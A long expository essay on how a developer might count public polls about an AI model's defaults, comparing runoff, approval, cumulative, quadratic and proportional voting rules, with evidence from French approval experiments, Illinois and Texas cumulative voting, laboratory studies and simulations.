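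In a runoff, participants only have to decide which of two replies they prefer. This is usually easier than deciding whether a reply is good enough, as approval voting requires. People with the same order of preference cast the same ballot, however strict or lenient they are. A runoff also works well with near-duplicate replies, as long as people rank both versions.

The winner can also claim a majority over its last rival, as B did when it beat A by 66 to 34. But that result compares B only with the other finalist, and C would have beaten B by 70 to 30. The majority is also only of the ballots that still rank one of the two finalists, which may be far fewer than all the ballots cast. Still, people are used to winners with a majority or many first choices. McCune and colleagues warn that the public might resist a rule that elects the candidate whom the fewest people put first. C, with its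 ten first places, could face the same reaction.

These are good reasons to use a runoff if the developer wants a default that is many people's favourite. They are weaker if the developer wants one that most people find acceptable, since a runoff doesn't measure acceptability. Even then, a runoff is safer than single choice, because it avoids winners like A and tends to do better on the veto test.

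### What the French experiments found

France provides the best direct comparison, because the same voters used approval ballots and official ones on the same day. Under the official method, each voter names one candidate, and if nobody has a majority, the top two meet in a second round two weeks later. This differs from a ranked-choice runoff but shares its weakness, since a candidate with few first choices is eliminated early.

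*Approval Voting* (Laslier and Vander Straeten, 2003) reports on the 2002 experiment in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and the university town of Orsay. The 2,597 participants were about 80 percent of the people who voted officially. In 2007, 2,836 people in three other towns cast experimental ballots. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2012 experiment, in which all 4,319 voters at five polling stations in three places were invited and 2,340 took part. They marked an average of 2.58 of the ten candidates.

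The participants weren't representative of French voters. In 2002, for example, few supporters of the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen, Marine Le Pen's father, agreed to take part. The researchers therefore adjusted the results to match the national vote. For 2012, they used only the 1,294 ballots on which people also said how they had voted in the official election. The table shows the adjusted approval shares alongside the official first-round results for the main candidates.

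| Year | Official first round | Approval, adjusted to France |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Chirac 19.9%, Le Pen 16.9%, Jospin 16.2%, Bayrou 6.8% | Chirac 36.7%, Jospin 32.9%, Bayrou 27.1%, Le Pen 25.1% |
| 2007 | Sarkozy 31.2%, Royal 25.9%, Bayrou 18.8% | Bayrou 42.8%, Royal 41.6%, Sarkozy 35.9% |
| 2012 | Hollande 28.6%, Sarkozy 27.2%, Le Pen 17.9%, Mélenchon 11.1%, Bayrou 9.1% | Hollande 49.4%, Sarkozy 40.5%, Bayrou 39.2%, Mélenchon 39.1%, Le Pen 27.4% |

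In the 2002 and 2012 French presidential elections, the official winner also came first on approval, but the rankings differed more below first place. In 2002, Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the second round and lost it by 82 percent to 18. Approval voting would have put him fourth and sent Lionel Jospin, a former prime minister, into the second round instead.

Only in 2007 does approval voting produce a different winner, the centrist François Bayrou, and that result is fragile. He leads Ségolène Royal by 1.2 points, and only after the statistical adjustment. In the unadjusted results he came second in all three towns, behind Royal in two and behind Nicolas Sarkozy by a tenth of a point in the third. The adjustment is reasonable, since Sarkozy's voters were over-represented in the experiment and Bayrou's slightly under-represented, but the evidence that approval voting would have given France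 a different president depends on it.

Baujard and Igersheim also noticed that many of the single-mark ballots in 2007 were for Sarkozy, the only candidate of the traditional right. His supporters may have had nobody else to approve of, so these could well be honest ballots.

The 2012 data show more clearly which kinds of candidates gain from approval voting. Baujard and colleagues call candidates "inclusive" if many people like them, though not necessarily best, and "exclusive" if they arouse strong feelings for or against. Among people who had officially voted for someone else, 33 percent approved of Bayrou and 31 percent of the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon, but only 19 percent approved of Sarkozy and 12 percent of Marine Le Pen. So approval voting rewarded broader support, and not only for centrists.

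Approval voting didn't reward the centre enough to elect Bayrou in 2012, even though Baujard and colleagues think he would probably have won every two-way vote that year. *What approval voting reveals about the preferences of French voters* offers a possible reason. Many people in the 2012 experiment approved of candidates on both the left and the right but not of those in between. People on either side may not accept a compromise that looks obvious to an outsider. The same could happen to a reply that an organiser writes as a compromise between *own view* and *decline*.

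### What simulations add

Experiments with real elections are rare, so researchers also simulate them. For the simulations mentioned earlier, McCune and colleagues used the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, to place 100,001 imaginary voters per state on a line of length 1 from very liberal to very conservative. They picked four voters at random as candidates, had every voter rank them by closeness, and repeated this 100,000 times for each state. They compared the runoff's winner with the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote.

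When everyone in a polarised electorate ranked all four candidates, the runoff's winner was on average 0.142 from the voter in the middle, 40.6 percent farther than the Condorcet winner's 0.101. When voters ranked only candidates within 0.26 of their own position, the averages were 0.148 and 0.144, a difference of 2.8 percent. The gap shrank mainly because the Condorcet method's winners were farther from the middle than before, while the runoff's average barely changed.

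This is a concern for approval voting too. Ranking only the candidates within a certain distance is much like approving only those candidates, and a compromise candidate does worse under any method if voters leave it off their ballots.

McCune and colleagues didn't simulate approval voting, but they included the Bucklin method, which is fairly similar. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, Bucklin adds everyone's second choices at full value, then third choices if necessary. In the version of the simulation with short ballots, abstention and some uncertainty about where candidates stood, Bucklin had the most central winners in 29 states, the Borda count in 21 and the runoff in one. This suggests that counting second choices from the start helps moderate candidates even when many people rank only one or two candidates.

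Being close to the middle voter isn't the same as being broad, though. Mukherjee (2026), in *Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback*, gives an example with four voters at 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 on a line. A winner at 0.85 is at the median but 0.85 away from the voter at 0, while a winner at 0.5 is within 0.5 of everyone. Mukherjee therefore compares voting methods by the distance from the winner to the farthest voter, using 1,134 simulated series of elections with 900 voters each.

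The distance from the winner to the most distant voter was largest under single choice and the runoff. It was smaller under methods that use more of each ballot, including two-way contests and score voting, in which people grade every candidate. In one typical series, the first winner under single choice was 0.92 from the most distant voter, compared with 0.61 under both two-way contests and score voting. The simulations included approval voting, but the ranking of methods leaves it out. Approval voting is score voting with only the grades 0 and 1, so it might well do better than the runoff, but that is a guess. One person with unusual views among 900 can determine a method's score on this measure, so an organiser would do better to look at the least satisfied tenth of participants.

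### What carries over to a poll on defaults

Single-mark voting should be less common in a poll about an assistant's defaults than it was in St. Louis. The poll has no parties or campaigns to tell D's supporters to mark only D, and few participants will have a lifelong loyalty to *decline*. They also don't see forecasts, so they have little basis for strategy. Some would still mark only one option because they misunderstood the instructions or rushed, and haste probably explains many of the short ballots in runoffs.

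Another benefit of having no campaigns is that voters can judge more independently. Prasad writes that the philosopher and mathematician Condorcet wanted people to vote by mail rather than in assemblies, because he thought assemblies create parties and party members stop thinking for themselves. People who answer an online survey alone come close to this. But campaigns also inform voters, and poll participants may be judging replies to a question they have never considered, so even honest and independent marks could change after five minutes' thought.

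The French experiments are more like a developer's poll than the St. Louis elections in that their ballots were only advisory, but the St. Louis lists are closer in length to a developer's. A developer can't predict from either how many marks to expect when people choose among four replies and have no stake in any of them. Simulations that place everyone on a line from left to right are the least applicable, since people who agree about politics may still disagree about how blunt an assistant should be.

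A developer can show how secure its result is by publishing the number of missing marks that would change the winner, which is 41 for C. If a separate question shows that about five of the 64 left C unmarked although they would accept it, the result is safe. If about 35 did, the developer should treat the poll as a close contest between C and A.

The organiser can also add a final round like the one in St. Louis without holding another vote. If participants have ranked the options as well as marking the ones they approve, the organiser can see which of the two most-approved options more people prefer. In the poll of 100, these are C and A, and C wins by 66 to 34, so the most accepted option also has a majority over its closest rival. In the smaller example, X would beat Y by 60 to 40, and the 40 people who can't accept X would be no better off.

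## Letting people concentrate their points: cumulative voting

Under approval voting, a runoff or single choice between X and Y, the 60 can outvote the 40 who reject X. Cumulative voting wouldn't help the 40 either, because with ten points each they have 400, and the 60 can put 600 on X. The 40 have a better chance if the developer is choosing several values at once, because the majority then has to divide its points among several options while the 40 can put all of theirs on one.

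### How large a group has to be

Suppose a poll gives each of *N* voters *P* points and chooses the *k* options with the most points. A group that makes up a share *s* of the voters puts all its points on one option.

1. The group's option has *s* × *N* × *P* points.
2. To keep it out, the other voters need *k* rivals with at least that many points each, or *k* × *s* × *N* × *P* in all.
3. The other voters have only (1 − *s*) × *N* × *P* points.
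4. So they can't keep it out if *k* × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*, which is the same as *s* being greater than 1/(*k* + 1).

With three places, a group therefore needs more than a quarter of the voters to guarantee a place. In the poll of 100, D's 26 supporters just qualify. They hold 260 points, and three rivals would need 780 between them to match that, but the other 74 people have only 740. With two places, D's supporters would need to be more than a third of the voters. Two rivals need only 520 points to match D, so the other voters can deny D a place. If they each put all ten points on their favourite, A would get 340 and B 300. In the earlier two-winner counts, D won a place only because supporters of A and B gave some of their points to C.

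By the same reasoning, a larger group with more than *j*/(*k* + 1) of the voters can secure *j* places by dividing its points equally among *j* options. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation. An experiment*, prove that if a majority and a minority both use their votes as well as they can, each side's share of the places is close to its share of the voters. A minority of 40 percent would win four places out of ten.

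With a single winner, *k* is 1 and the threshold is half. A majority that agrees on one option can already elect it under single choice or a runoff, so the guarantee adds nothing when a developer is choosing one default. If every voter puts all ten points on one option, the totals are those of a single-choice vote multiplied by ten, so A would win the poll of 100.

Even with several places, the guarantee only helps a group get an option in. It doesn't help anyone keep one out, and it doesn't favour compromises. With three places, A, B and D win if everyone concentrates their points, and also if A's and B's supporters give eight points to their favourite and two to C. Ninety people get an option they accept, but C, which 74 people accept, loses, and both options that failed the veto test win. Top-k approval would instead choose C, A and B, leaving D's 26 supporters without an option they accept.

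### Coordination, waste and tactics

D's supporters can secure a place only if nearly all of them concentrate their points on D. If one of the 26 put all ten points on C, D would have 250 points and the other options would share 750, enough for three rivals to tie with D at 250 each.

Near-duplicate options can also split a group's points. If the organiser had listed two versions of D and its supporters had divided evenly between them, each version would get 130 points and lose to A, B and C on the eight-and-two split. A larger group can also concentrate its points too much. In a vote for three places, 52 people can secure two, but if they put all their points on one option, they secure only one place and more than half of their 520 points have no effect on the result.

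*Minority Representation under Cumulative and Limited Voting* (Brockington, Donovan and colleagues, 1998) describes the same two errors in elections. A party that nominates too many candidates spreads its supporters' votes too thinly, and one that nominates too few wastes votes that might have won another seat. Party leaders usually deal with this by limiting nominations and telling supporters how to vote. Participants in a developer's poll have no leaders to do this and don't know each other.

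This matters less for D's supporters, who accept only D and so would naturally put all their votes on it, as long as the organiser merges near-duplicates. A group with several acceptable options has a harder task. In Peoria, Illinois, voters just mark candidates, and the count divides each voter's five votes equally among the names marked. This saves some arithmetic, but somebody still has to work out how many names the group should mark.

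A different problem is that tactical voters may have no reason to split their points. Suppose a participant thinks every point is equally likely to change the result, whichever option she gives it to. A point on her second choice is then worth less to her than a point on her first, so she should put everything on her favourite, even if she likes the second option nearly as much. If she knows which two options are in contention, she should put everything on whichever she prefers.

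That can sometimes help a compromise. If B's supporters had known that the race was between A and C, they could have elected C by putting all ten points on it. But people answering a survey rarely know which options are leading, so their tactics would more often favour their first choice.

An organiser could forbid people to concentrate their points. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) describes a rule of this kind in the Swiss city of Aarau, where anyone who used three or more tokens had to spread them over at least three projects. Such rules make it harder for a minority to guarantee itself a place. If nobody may put more than half of their points on one option, a group needs more than 40 percent of the voters to be sure of one of three places, compared with more than 25 percent without the limit.

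### Moving wasted points automatically

Skowron, Szufa and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Budgeting with Cumulative Votes*, propose counting rules that coordinate votes so that voters don't have to. The rules are for city budgets, in which projects have different costs, but they also work for choosing values if every value needs the same number of points to win a place. That number is the total number of points divided by the number of places.

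Suppose twelve people with ten points each choose three values, so that each place requires 40 of the 120 points. Eight people each give nine points to candour and one to brevity. Three give all ten points to gentleness, and one gives all ten to humour.

| Value | Points | After candour pays 40 and passes on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | 72 | wins |
| Gentleness | 30 | 30 |
| Humour | 10 | 10 |
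| Brevity | 8 | 40 |

An ordinary count elects candour, gentleness and humour, although only one person supports humour. With transfers, candour keeps the 40 points it needs, and its other 32 go to brevity, the only other value candour's supporters chose. That gives brevity exactly 40 points and a place. Gentleness takes the last place because it has more points than humour.

When no option has enough points to be selected, Skowron and colleagues consider two ways to continue. One is to eliminate the weakest option and move its points to the other options its supporters chose, much as in a runoff. They prefer to keep every option and look for one that would have enough if its supporters moved points to it from their other choices, starting with the option that already has the most points.

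The difference changes the winners in the poll of 100. With three places, the threshold is about 333 points. If A's and B's supporters give eight points to their favourite and two to C, no option reaches the threshold at first. Elimination removes C, and the winners are A, B and D, as in an ordinary count. Under the preferred rule, A's supporters move points from C to A until A reaches the threshold. C then wins a place using points that B's supporters had given to B, and D takes the last place with the most points remaining. The winners are A, C and D, and every participant accepts at least one of them.

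Skowron and colleagues give an example in which an ordinary count leaves a large minority with nothing. A hundred voters choose ten projects from 20, all costing the same. Sixty voters divide their points equally among ten of the projects, and the other 40 do the same with the remaining ten. An ordinary count funds all ten of the larger group's projects. The rules with transfers fund six of them and four of the smaller group's. The 40 could have won those four places without transfers by putting all their points on the same four projects, but they would have had to know that four was the right number.

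Transfers therefore reduce how much a group has to agree on. Under an ordinary count, its members have to divide their points correctly. If the rule eliminates options, they only have to support the same few options and no others, in any proportions, provided the group is large enough to win a place for each. Under the preferred rule, their shared list can even be longer than the number of places they have enough points to win. But Skowron and colleagues prove this only for groups with the full share of points for each place, which for one place in three means a third of the voters. D's 26 supporters fall short of that, and got their place only because nobody else had more points left.

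In simulations of a city with suburbs, an ordinary count left 25.4 percent of voters with no winning project they had supported, while the rules with transfers left 2.1 to 3.5 percent. Skowron and colleagues also recounted Warsaw's 2019 vote, in which 86,721 people approved up to ten projects each, by treating the approvals as equal shares of a budget. The city's own method left 5.1 percent of voters with none of the projects they had supported, and the rules with transfers left about half that. But a count without transfers did just as well once it divided each project's support by its cost, so most of the gain in Warsaw may have come from choosing cheaper projects. A developer couldn't expect that part of the improvement, because values have no costs.

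Transfers also make the count harder to explain and can produce odd results. In one example, three projects cost the same and there is only enough money for one. The winning project would lose if some voters moved a few points to it from a rival, because that rival would be eliminated sooner and the project would face a stronger opponent at the end. In an ordinary points count, gaining points can't make an option lose when all the options cost the same.

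### Quadratic voting and free ratings

In quadratic voting, casting one vote for an option uses one point, two votes use four, three use nine and ten use 100. Someone with 100 points can cast ten votes for one option or five votes for each of four options, so spreading points gives more votes in total.

Under quadratic voting, each additional vote for an option costs more than the last, so a voter does best to stop when the next vote is no longer worth its price. If she likes one option twice as much as another and thinks every vote is equally likely to matter, she should cast twice as many votes for it. Under cumulative voting, she should put all her votes on her favourite.

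Quadratic voting favours comprom
ise options more than cumulative voting does. Suppose everyone in the poll of 100 has 100 points, and A's and B's supporters put 80 on their favourite and 20 on C. Under cumulative voting, C comes last. Under quadratic voting, if the organiser allows fractions of a vote, 80 points give about 8.9 votes and 20 points give about 4.5. C then wins with 386 votes, ahead of A with 304, B with 268 and D with 260.

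It is less kind to minorities. The other voters can spread their points over *k* rivals and get more votes for doing so, which raises the threshold from 1/(*k* + 1) to 1/(1 + √*k*):

| Places | Share needed to secure one, cumulative | Share needed to secure one, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 2 | more than 33% | more than 41% |
| 3 | more than 25% | more than 37% |
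| 5 | more than 17% | more than 31% |
| 9 | more than 10% | more than 25% |

D's supporters would lose their guaranteed place in a set of three. They could cast 260 votes for D, but if the other 74 people each cast five votes for A, five for B and five for C, those three would get 370 votes each.

Free ratings, such as the −10 to 10 scores in OpenAI's CoVal data, don't limit the total points a person can give, so people can support one option without reducing their support for another. In the poll of 100, the 74 people outside D's camp could each give ten points to each of A, B and C, putting all three far ahead of D. With ratings, only a majority can be sure of getting an option chosen, however many places there are.

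Dividing a fixed budget isn't always voting. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), a language model acting as a "Policy Writer" considers interviews with representatives of the public, governments and companies, then divides 100 percent of the funding among four priorities. The model alone decides the split, so no group has points to concentrate.

### What happened in Illinois

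Illinois adopted cumulative voting for its state House in 1870 and abolished it in 1980. Each district elected three members, and voters had three votes each, which they could divide among candidates or give to just one. A party with more than a quarter of a district's voters could therefore secure a seat.

After the Civil War, Republicans dominated northern Illinois and Democrats dominated the south. Illinois Issues' *History of cumulative voting, 1870-1970* reports that in 1867 only eight of the 60 Republicans in the House came from the south and five of the 25 Democrats from the north. In the first election under cumulative voting, 23 of 86 Republicans came from the south and 36 of 67 Democrats from the north. The House had grown from 85 members to 153, but the share of each party's members from the region where it was weaker also rose.

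The method also gave the two parties seats in close proportion to their votes. According to Illinois Issues' *The effects of the cutback*, the Republican share of House seats in the elections of 1972 to 1980 differed from the party's share of the two-party vote by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the state Senate, where each district elected one member by single choice, the average difference was 3.0 points, or 1.5 without the 1974 election.

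Smaller parties did badly. In 1906 the Prohibition, Socialist and Labor parties together won 15 percent of the vote but only three seats. This fits the voting rule, under which a party needs the support of more than a quarter of a district's voters to be sure of a seat there.

The parties' solution to the coordination problem was bad for voters. Each party nominated only as many candidates as it expected to elect, often two from the stronger party and one from the weaker. In 55 percent of the 510 House races between 1916 and 1934, three candidates stood for three seats, leaving voters with no choice in the general election. The 1970 constitution made each party nominate at least two candidates per district, and from 1972 to 1980 only 4 percent of House races were uncontested, compared with 7 percent in the Senate. A developer's poll can avoid this problem if the organiser doesn't let groups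 negotiate what goes on the list.

Opponents of the repeal had warned that it would reduce the number of women and Black members. Everson, in *The Cutback at 10*, found that it didn't. The House shrank from 177 members to 118 but still had 14 Black members, so their share rose from about 8 to 12 percent. The share of women also rose slightly. Chicago Republicans and suburban Democrats, who had often voted against their own parties, nearly disappeared. Lawmakers redrew the districts at about the same time, so not all of this change was due to the voting method.

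FairVote's *Black Representation Under Cumulative Voting in IL* argues that cumulative voting mattered more for Black candidates earlier. FairVote, which campaigns for proportional voting, thinks white-majority districts almost certainly elected most of the Black House members between 1954 and 1964. Both accounts could be right. A minority concentrated in one area can win single-member districts there, but one scattered across many districts needs another way to combine its votes. People who share a view on how an assistant should behave are more like the scattered minority, since they have no district of their own.

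### Local governments and voting-rights cases

Many American towns used to elect their whole council at once and give each voter one vote per seat, which let a united majority win every seat. Minority voters challenged this under the Voting Rights Act, the 1965 federal law against racial discrimination in voting. Protect Democracy's *Proportional Representation and the Voting Rights Act* (2024) reports that governments have adopted proportional or semi-proportional methods dozens of times as a remedy, typically through settlements. These governments include more than two dozen local jurisdictions in Texas, according to FairVote's *Cumulative Voting at Work in Texas*.

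Brockington and colleagues studied 96 elections in 62 mostly small jurisdictions, nearly all in Texas, Alabama and North Carolina. Seventy-nine used cumulative voting, and 17 used limited voting, in which people have fewer votes than there are seats. The minority was less than half of the voting-age population in every jurisdiction.

| Largest minority | Elections | With a minority candidate | With a minority winner |
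|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 66 | 47 | 33 |
| African-American | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Native American | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In elections that used cumulative or limited voting, at least one African-American candidate almost always won where any stood, and African-Americans' share of seats rose nearly in step with their share of the population. In the 11 elections that used cumulative voting, each additional percentage point of population was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more of the seats. The figure for limited voting was 1.1, but with so few elections the difference could be due to chance.

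In the Latino jurisdictions, Latinos' share of the population hardly predicted their share of seats. Brockington and colleagues give three reasons: often no Latino candidate ran, turnout among Latino voters was low, and Texas towns tended to fill only two or three seats at a time. In the 14 Texas places with turnout figures and Latino candidates, turnout among Latino voters did predict Latinos' share of seats.

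Under the 1/(*k* + 1) formula, a group needs a larger share of the votes to secure a seat when fewer seats are filled at once. The places using cumulative voting had an average of about six seats but filled only about three per election. A group needs a little over 14 percent of the votes to secure one of six seats, but more than 25 percent to secure one of three. A developer who holds two polls for three values each would put small groups at the same disadvantage. One poll for all six values would protect them better, although participants would have more options to consider.

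These results can't isolate the effect of the ballot itself. Minorities in these places had often just brought a lawsuit, so they may have been unusually well organised and motivated.

### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can change only the ballot. Gerber, Morton and Rietz (1998), in *Minority Representation in Multimember Districts*, ran elections with two seats, two majority candidates and one minority candidate. The minority candidate won significantly more seats under cumulative voting than when people could give each candidate only one vote. But when minority voters saw a big difference between the two majority candidates, they were more likely to give some of their votes to one of them, and the minority candidate won less often.

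That applies to D's supporters. They rank C second and A last, so they have a reason to give C a few points to help it beat A. But doing so could make D lose its place.

Casella and colleagues studied turnout as well as seats. They ran their experiment online in 2020 with 208 participants, mostly students at two New York colleges. In each election, four majority members faced two or three minority members for two or four seats. Voting cost each person a random amount between 0 and 100, and each member of a party that won every seat earned 400. Participants decided only whether to vote. The researchers gave each side the theoretically optimal number of candidates and divided each person's votes equally among them.

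| Minority members | Seats | Change in minority turnout | Change in minority's share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +24 points | +16 points |
| 2 | 4 | +15 points | +20 points |
| 3 | 2 | +9 points | +20 points |
| 3 | 4 | +7 points | +22 points |

The changes come from the researchers' statistical models and compare cumulative voting with an election in which voters give one vote to each of their party's candidates. Theory predicted lower majority turnout in all four cases, but turnout clearly fell only when three minority members competed for two seats. This helps explain why a minority of two competing for two seats won less than the 42 percent of seats that theory predicted, although cumulative voting still more than doubled its share.

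In the published version, *Minority turnout and representation under cumulative voting. An experiment* (2023), Casella and colleagues acknowledge that cumulative voting's real-world successes may partly reflect minority activism. The experiment rules out that explanation, but participants also couldn't divide their votes badly, so it shows what concentrated votes can achieve once somebody has worked out how to concentrate them. The turnout result matters less to a developer that pays people to complete a survey than to one that runs an open online poll.

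### Do points measure strength of feeling?

Cumulative voting lets people show how much an option matters to them relative to the others on the list. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes a minority voter who raises "a stronger voice" for an option by giving it most of her points. Supporters often present this as a way for people to show how much they care, but the points don't show who cares more, because everyone has the same number, including people who hardly care about the result. Someone who gives an option eight points out of ten may care less about it than someone who gives it three.

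In the earlier example, 90 people mildly prefer a jokey tone when users describe an illness, and ten find it unbearable. If the poll asks only about this, with a plain tone as the alternative, the ten can together give the plain tone 100 points. The jokey tone still wins by 540 to 460 if the other 90 each give it six points and the plain tone four. Many of the 90 would probably give the jokey tone all ten of their points, since the poll has no other issue to use them on.

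The ten do better when each voter has one budget of points for several questions. Suppose the poll asks about ten defaults, and each of the 90 puts one point on every question. The jokey tone gets 90 points, and the ten can defeat it by putting all 100 of theirs on the plain tone. This leaves them no say over the other nine defaults, so it is better evidence of strong feeling than a high rating that requires giving up nothing.

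However, any ten people who act together can do the same. People campaigning for the assistant to treat a conspiracy theory as an open question would each have as many points as the people who are ill, and would probably be better coordinated. The points can't show whether a group is deeply affected or just well organised.

An organiser can test for tactical voting by telling a random half of participants how the options stood in a pilot poll. If that half divide their points differently but accept the same options as everyone else, the points partly reflect how they expect the vote to go. The organiser can also ask people separately how a default would affect them, and check whether those who report a serious effect are the ones concentrating their points.

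None of this helps a group that barely appears in the sample. People with a particular serious illness might make up 1 percent of the public, or about ten people in a poll of 1,000. Concentrating their points would guarantee them one winning option only if the poll had at least 100 winners. A developer who knows that a default seriously affects such a group should ask its members directly, and may have to rule out the replies they find unacceptable before the wider public votes.

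## Choosing several values at once

Under cumulative voting, a minority can win a place for a value it supports, but only if its members concentrate their points on the right options. Some counting rules can give minorities a place without this strategy, using ordinary approval ballots or rankings. When a poll selects several values, the counting rule can matter more than the type of ballot.

### When one majority takes every place

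Suppose 100 people choose five values for an assistant from a list of ten. Sixty accept only options 1 to 5, and the other 40 accept only options 6 to 10.

**Top-k approval** selects the five options with the most marks. If 60 voters mark options 1 to 5 and 40 voters mark options 6 to 10, the majority's options fill all five places. A split of 51 to 49 would give the same result. The 40 voters can't prevent this by voting differently, because none of their options can get more than 40 marks without support from the majority. On a cumulative ballot with ten points per voter, they could secure two places by putting a combined 200 points on each of two options.

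**Proportional approval voting (PAV)** scores the possible splits as follows:

| Places for options 1–5 | Places for options 6–10 | PAV score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 | 1 | 165 |
| 3 | 2 | 170 |
| 2 | 3 | 163 |
| 1 | 4 | 143 |
| 0 | 5 | 91 |

With three places for the majority and two for the minority, each of the 60 majority voters adds 1 + ½ + ⅓ points and each of the 40 minority voters adds 1 + ½, for a total of 170. Giving the majority a fourth place would add 60 × ¼ = 15 points, but taking away the minority's second place would subtract 40 × ½ = 20.

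The **Method of Equal Shares** gives everyone the same amount of imaginary money:

1. Each person gets one credit. With 100 credits and five places, each option costs 20.
2. The people who accept an option split its cost equally. Options 1 to 5 cost their supporters a third of a credit each, and options 6 to 10 cost theirs half a credit.
3. The count buys the option with the lowest cost per supporter, then repeats. It buys three of options 1 to 5, which uses up the majority's credit.
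4. The 40 still have all their credit, which buys two of options 6 to 10.

Sometimes places are left unfilled because no remaining option's supporters have enough credit. If the poll of 100 had three places, each option would need 33.3 credits. C's 74 supporters could supply that, but then no other option's supporters would have enough left. One remedy is to give everyone slightly more credit until the count can fill all the places. Here that adds D and then A.

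**STV** needs rankings, so suppose everybody ranks the options they accept in numerical order, above all the others. With 100 votes and five places, the quota is 17. Option 1 wins with 60 first-choice votes, and its surplus of 43 goes to option 2. Option 2 then wins and passes 26 votes to option 3, which also wins, leaving nine for option 4. Option 6 wins with 40 first-choice votes and passes 23 to option 7, which takes the last place. The 60 voters have enough votes for three quotas and the 40 have enough for two, so the split would be the same whatever order people used within their own five.

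An organiser could also count all three ballots by simple totals:

| Ballot | Highest totals win | Proportional count |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: mark all five | 5 places to 0 | 3 to 2 (PAV or equal shares) |
| Cumulative: two points on each of the five | 5 to 0 | 3 to 2 (equal shares) |
| Ranking: own five on top | 5 to 0 (one point for each top-five place) | 3 to 2 (STV) |

Changing the counting method here gives two of the five places to different values, but the type of ballot has no effect. The table can include a row for cumulative voting because equal shares also works with points, as *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* notes.

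### Justified representation

In this example, top-k approval fails **justified representation**, the standard mentioned earlier for sets of Polis comments. With *n* voters and *k* places, it requires that every group of at least *n*/*k* voters who all accept the same option include someone who accepts at least one winner. Here the threshold is 20 people, so the group of 40 qualifies.

The condition requires only one satisfied member per group, but it covers every possible group, including groups in which nobody accepts any winner. If a set of winners passes, fewer than 20 of the people who accept none of the winners can agree on any one option.

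PAV and equal shares always provide justified representation. They also meet an extended version of it. If a group is twice the threshold size and its members all accept the same two options, at least one member must accept two of the winners. If a group is three times the threshold size and its members all accept the same three options, at least one must accept three winners, and so on. The basic condition would allow one place for the group of 60 and four for the group of 40, but the extended version allows only a split of three for the 60 and two for the 40.

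When voters fall into camps with entirely separate lists, as here, PAV gives each camp at least its exact share of the places, rounded down. *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) proves this for any rule that meets a condition slightly weaker than the extended one. Camps of 55 and 45 would have exact shares of 2.75 and 2.25 places, so each would get at least two.

The threshold of *n*/*k* is high when there are few places. With a single winner, it protects only an option that everybody accepts. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, therefore study a lower threshold, more than *n*/(*k* + 1), which also secures a group a place under cumulative voting. In the poll of 100 with three places, the two thresholds are 33.3 and 25, and D's 26 supporters fall between them. PAV always meets the lower threshold, and here it chooses A, C and D. Standard equal shares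 doesn't always meet it, but Casey and Elkind show that it does if everyone starts with a little more credit. An option then needs just over 25 people's credit, which D's supporters have.

Proportional approval voting (PAV) protects groups of the same size as cumulative voting does, without requiring them to coordinate. Members only have to mark the option they share. PAV's guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it ensures only that at least one member will approve of at least one winner, whereas a group that concentrates its points under cumulative voting gets the option it chose.

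No rule can guarantee more than this in every poll. If there are four groups of 25 people, each group accepts a different option, and only three options can be chosen, at least one group will get nothing it accepts. Becker and Frank (2025) point out in *On Minimal Achievable Quotas in Multiwinner Voting* that a particular poll may still allow protection for smaller groups, but finding the lowest possible threshold is computationally hard in general.

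The five winners under top-k approval have 300 marks between them, while the PAV winners have 260. *The Price of Justified Representation* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) studies this conflict between representation and total approval. Top-k approval suits an organiser who cares only about the total number of marks, but for a list that is supposed to be broad, leaving 40 people with nothing seems worse than losing 40 marks.

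### Computing the result, and gaming it

Ten options form only 252 sets of five, so a computer can score them all, but long lists form too many sets to score. A common shortcut builds the set one option at a time, each time adding the option that raises the PAV score most. Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues (2016), in *Proportional Justified Representation*, found that this shortcut provides justified representation with three, four or five places but can fail to do so with six or more.

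Casey and Elkind analyse a safer method for long lists. It starts from any set and swaps a winner for a loser whenever the swap raises the PAV score by at least 1/*k*². When no such swap remains, the set meets the extended condition at the lower threshold, though it may not have the highest possible PAV score.

PAV gives people a reason to hide some of what they accept. In the poll of 100 with two places, it chose C and D. If A's 34 supporters had guessed that C would win anyway and marked only A, then A and C would have won with a score of 74, against 66 for C and D. A's supporters would have got both of the options they accept, and D's supporters would have got nothing. At least 19 of the 34 would have to vote this way to change the result.

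This matters more for a developer than for a city, because the developer also wants the marks to measure acceptance. The risk grows if the developer repeats the poll every year and publishes the totals, because participants can then guess which options are safe.

### How often the rules fail

The 60/40 case is deliberately extreme. To see how often rules fail on more ordinary opinions, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, simulated polls in which 50 voters chose from five, six or seven options. They generated the voters' rankings in many different ways, from completely random to highly structured, and assumed that each voter accepted as many of their top options as there were places. These are some of the failure rates with seven options:

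| Method | A group of *n*/*k* sharing an accepted option gets nothing | An option that *n*/*k* voters rank first loses | An option that half the voters rank last wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k approval | under 0.1% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| PAV | never | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Equal shares | never | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| STV | under 0.1% | never | 3.7% |
| Random set | 4.9% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

Top-k approval almost never violated justified representation, and it never did so in the few dozen real rankings that Caiata and colleagues tested. It also chose sets very similar to PAV's.

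The simulations made this failure hard to produce, though. With seven options and four places, every voter accepts four options, and any four winners must include at least one of them. The same is true with five or six places, so the failure was impossible in half of the simulated cases. None of the models of opinion included two camps with separate lists. The results suggest that switching from top-k approval to PAV will usually change little. I think most organisers would agree that the switch is still worth making if they can't rule out a divided public beforehand.

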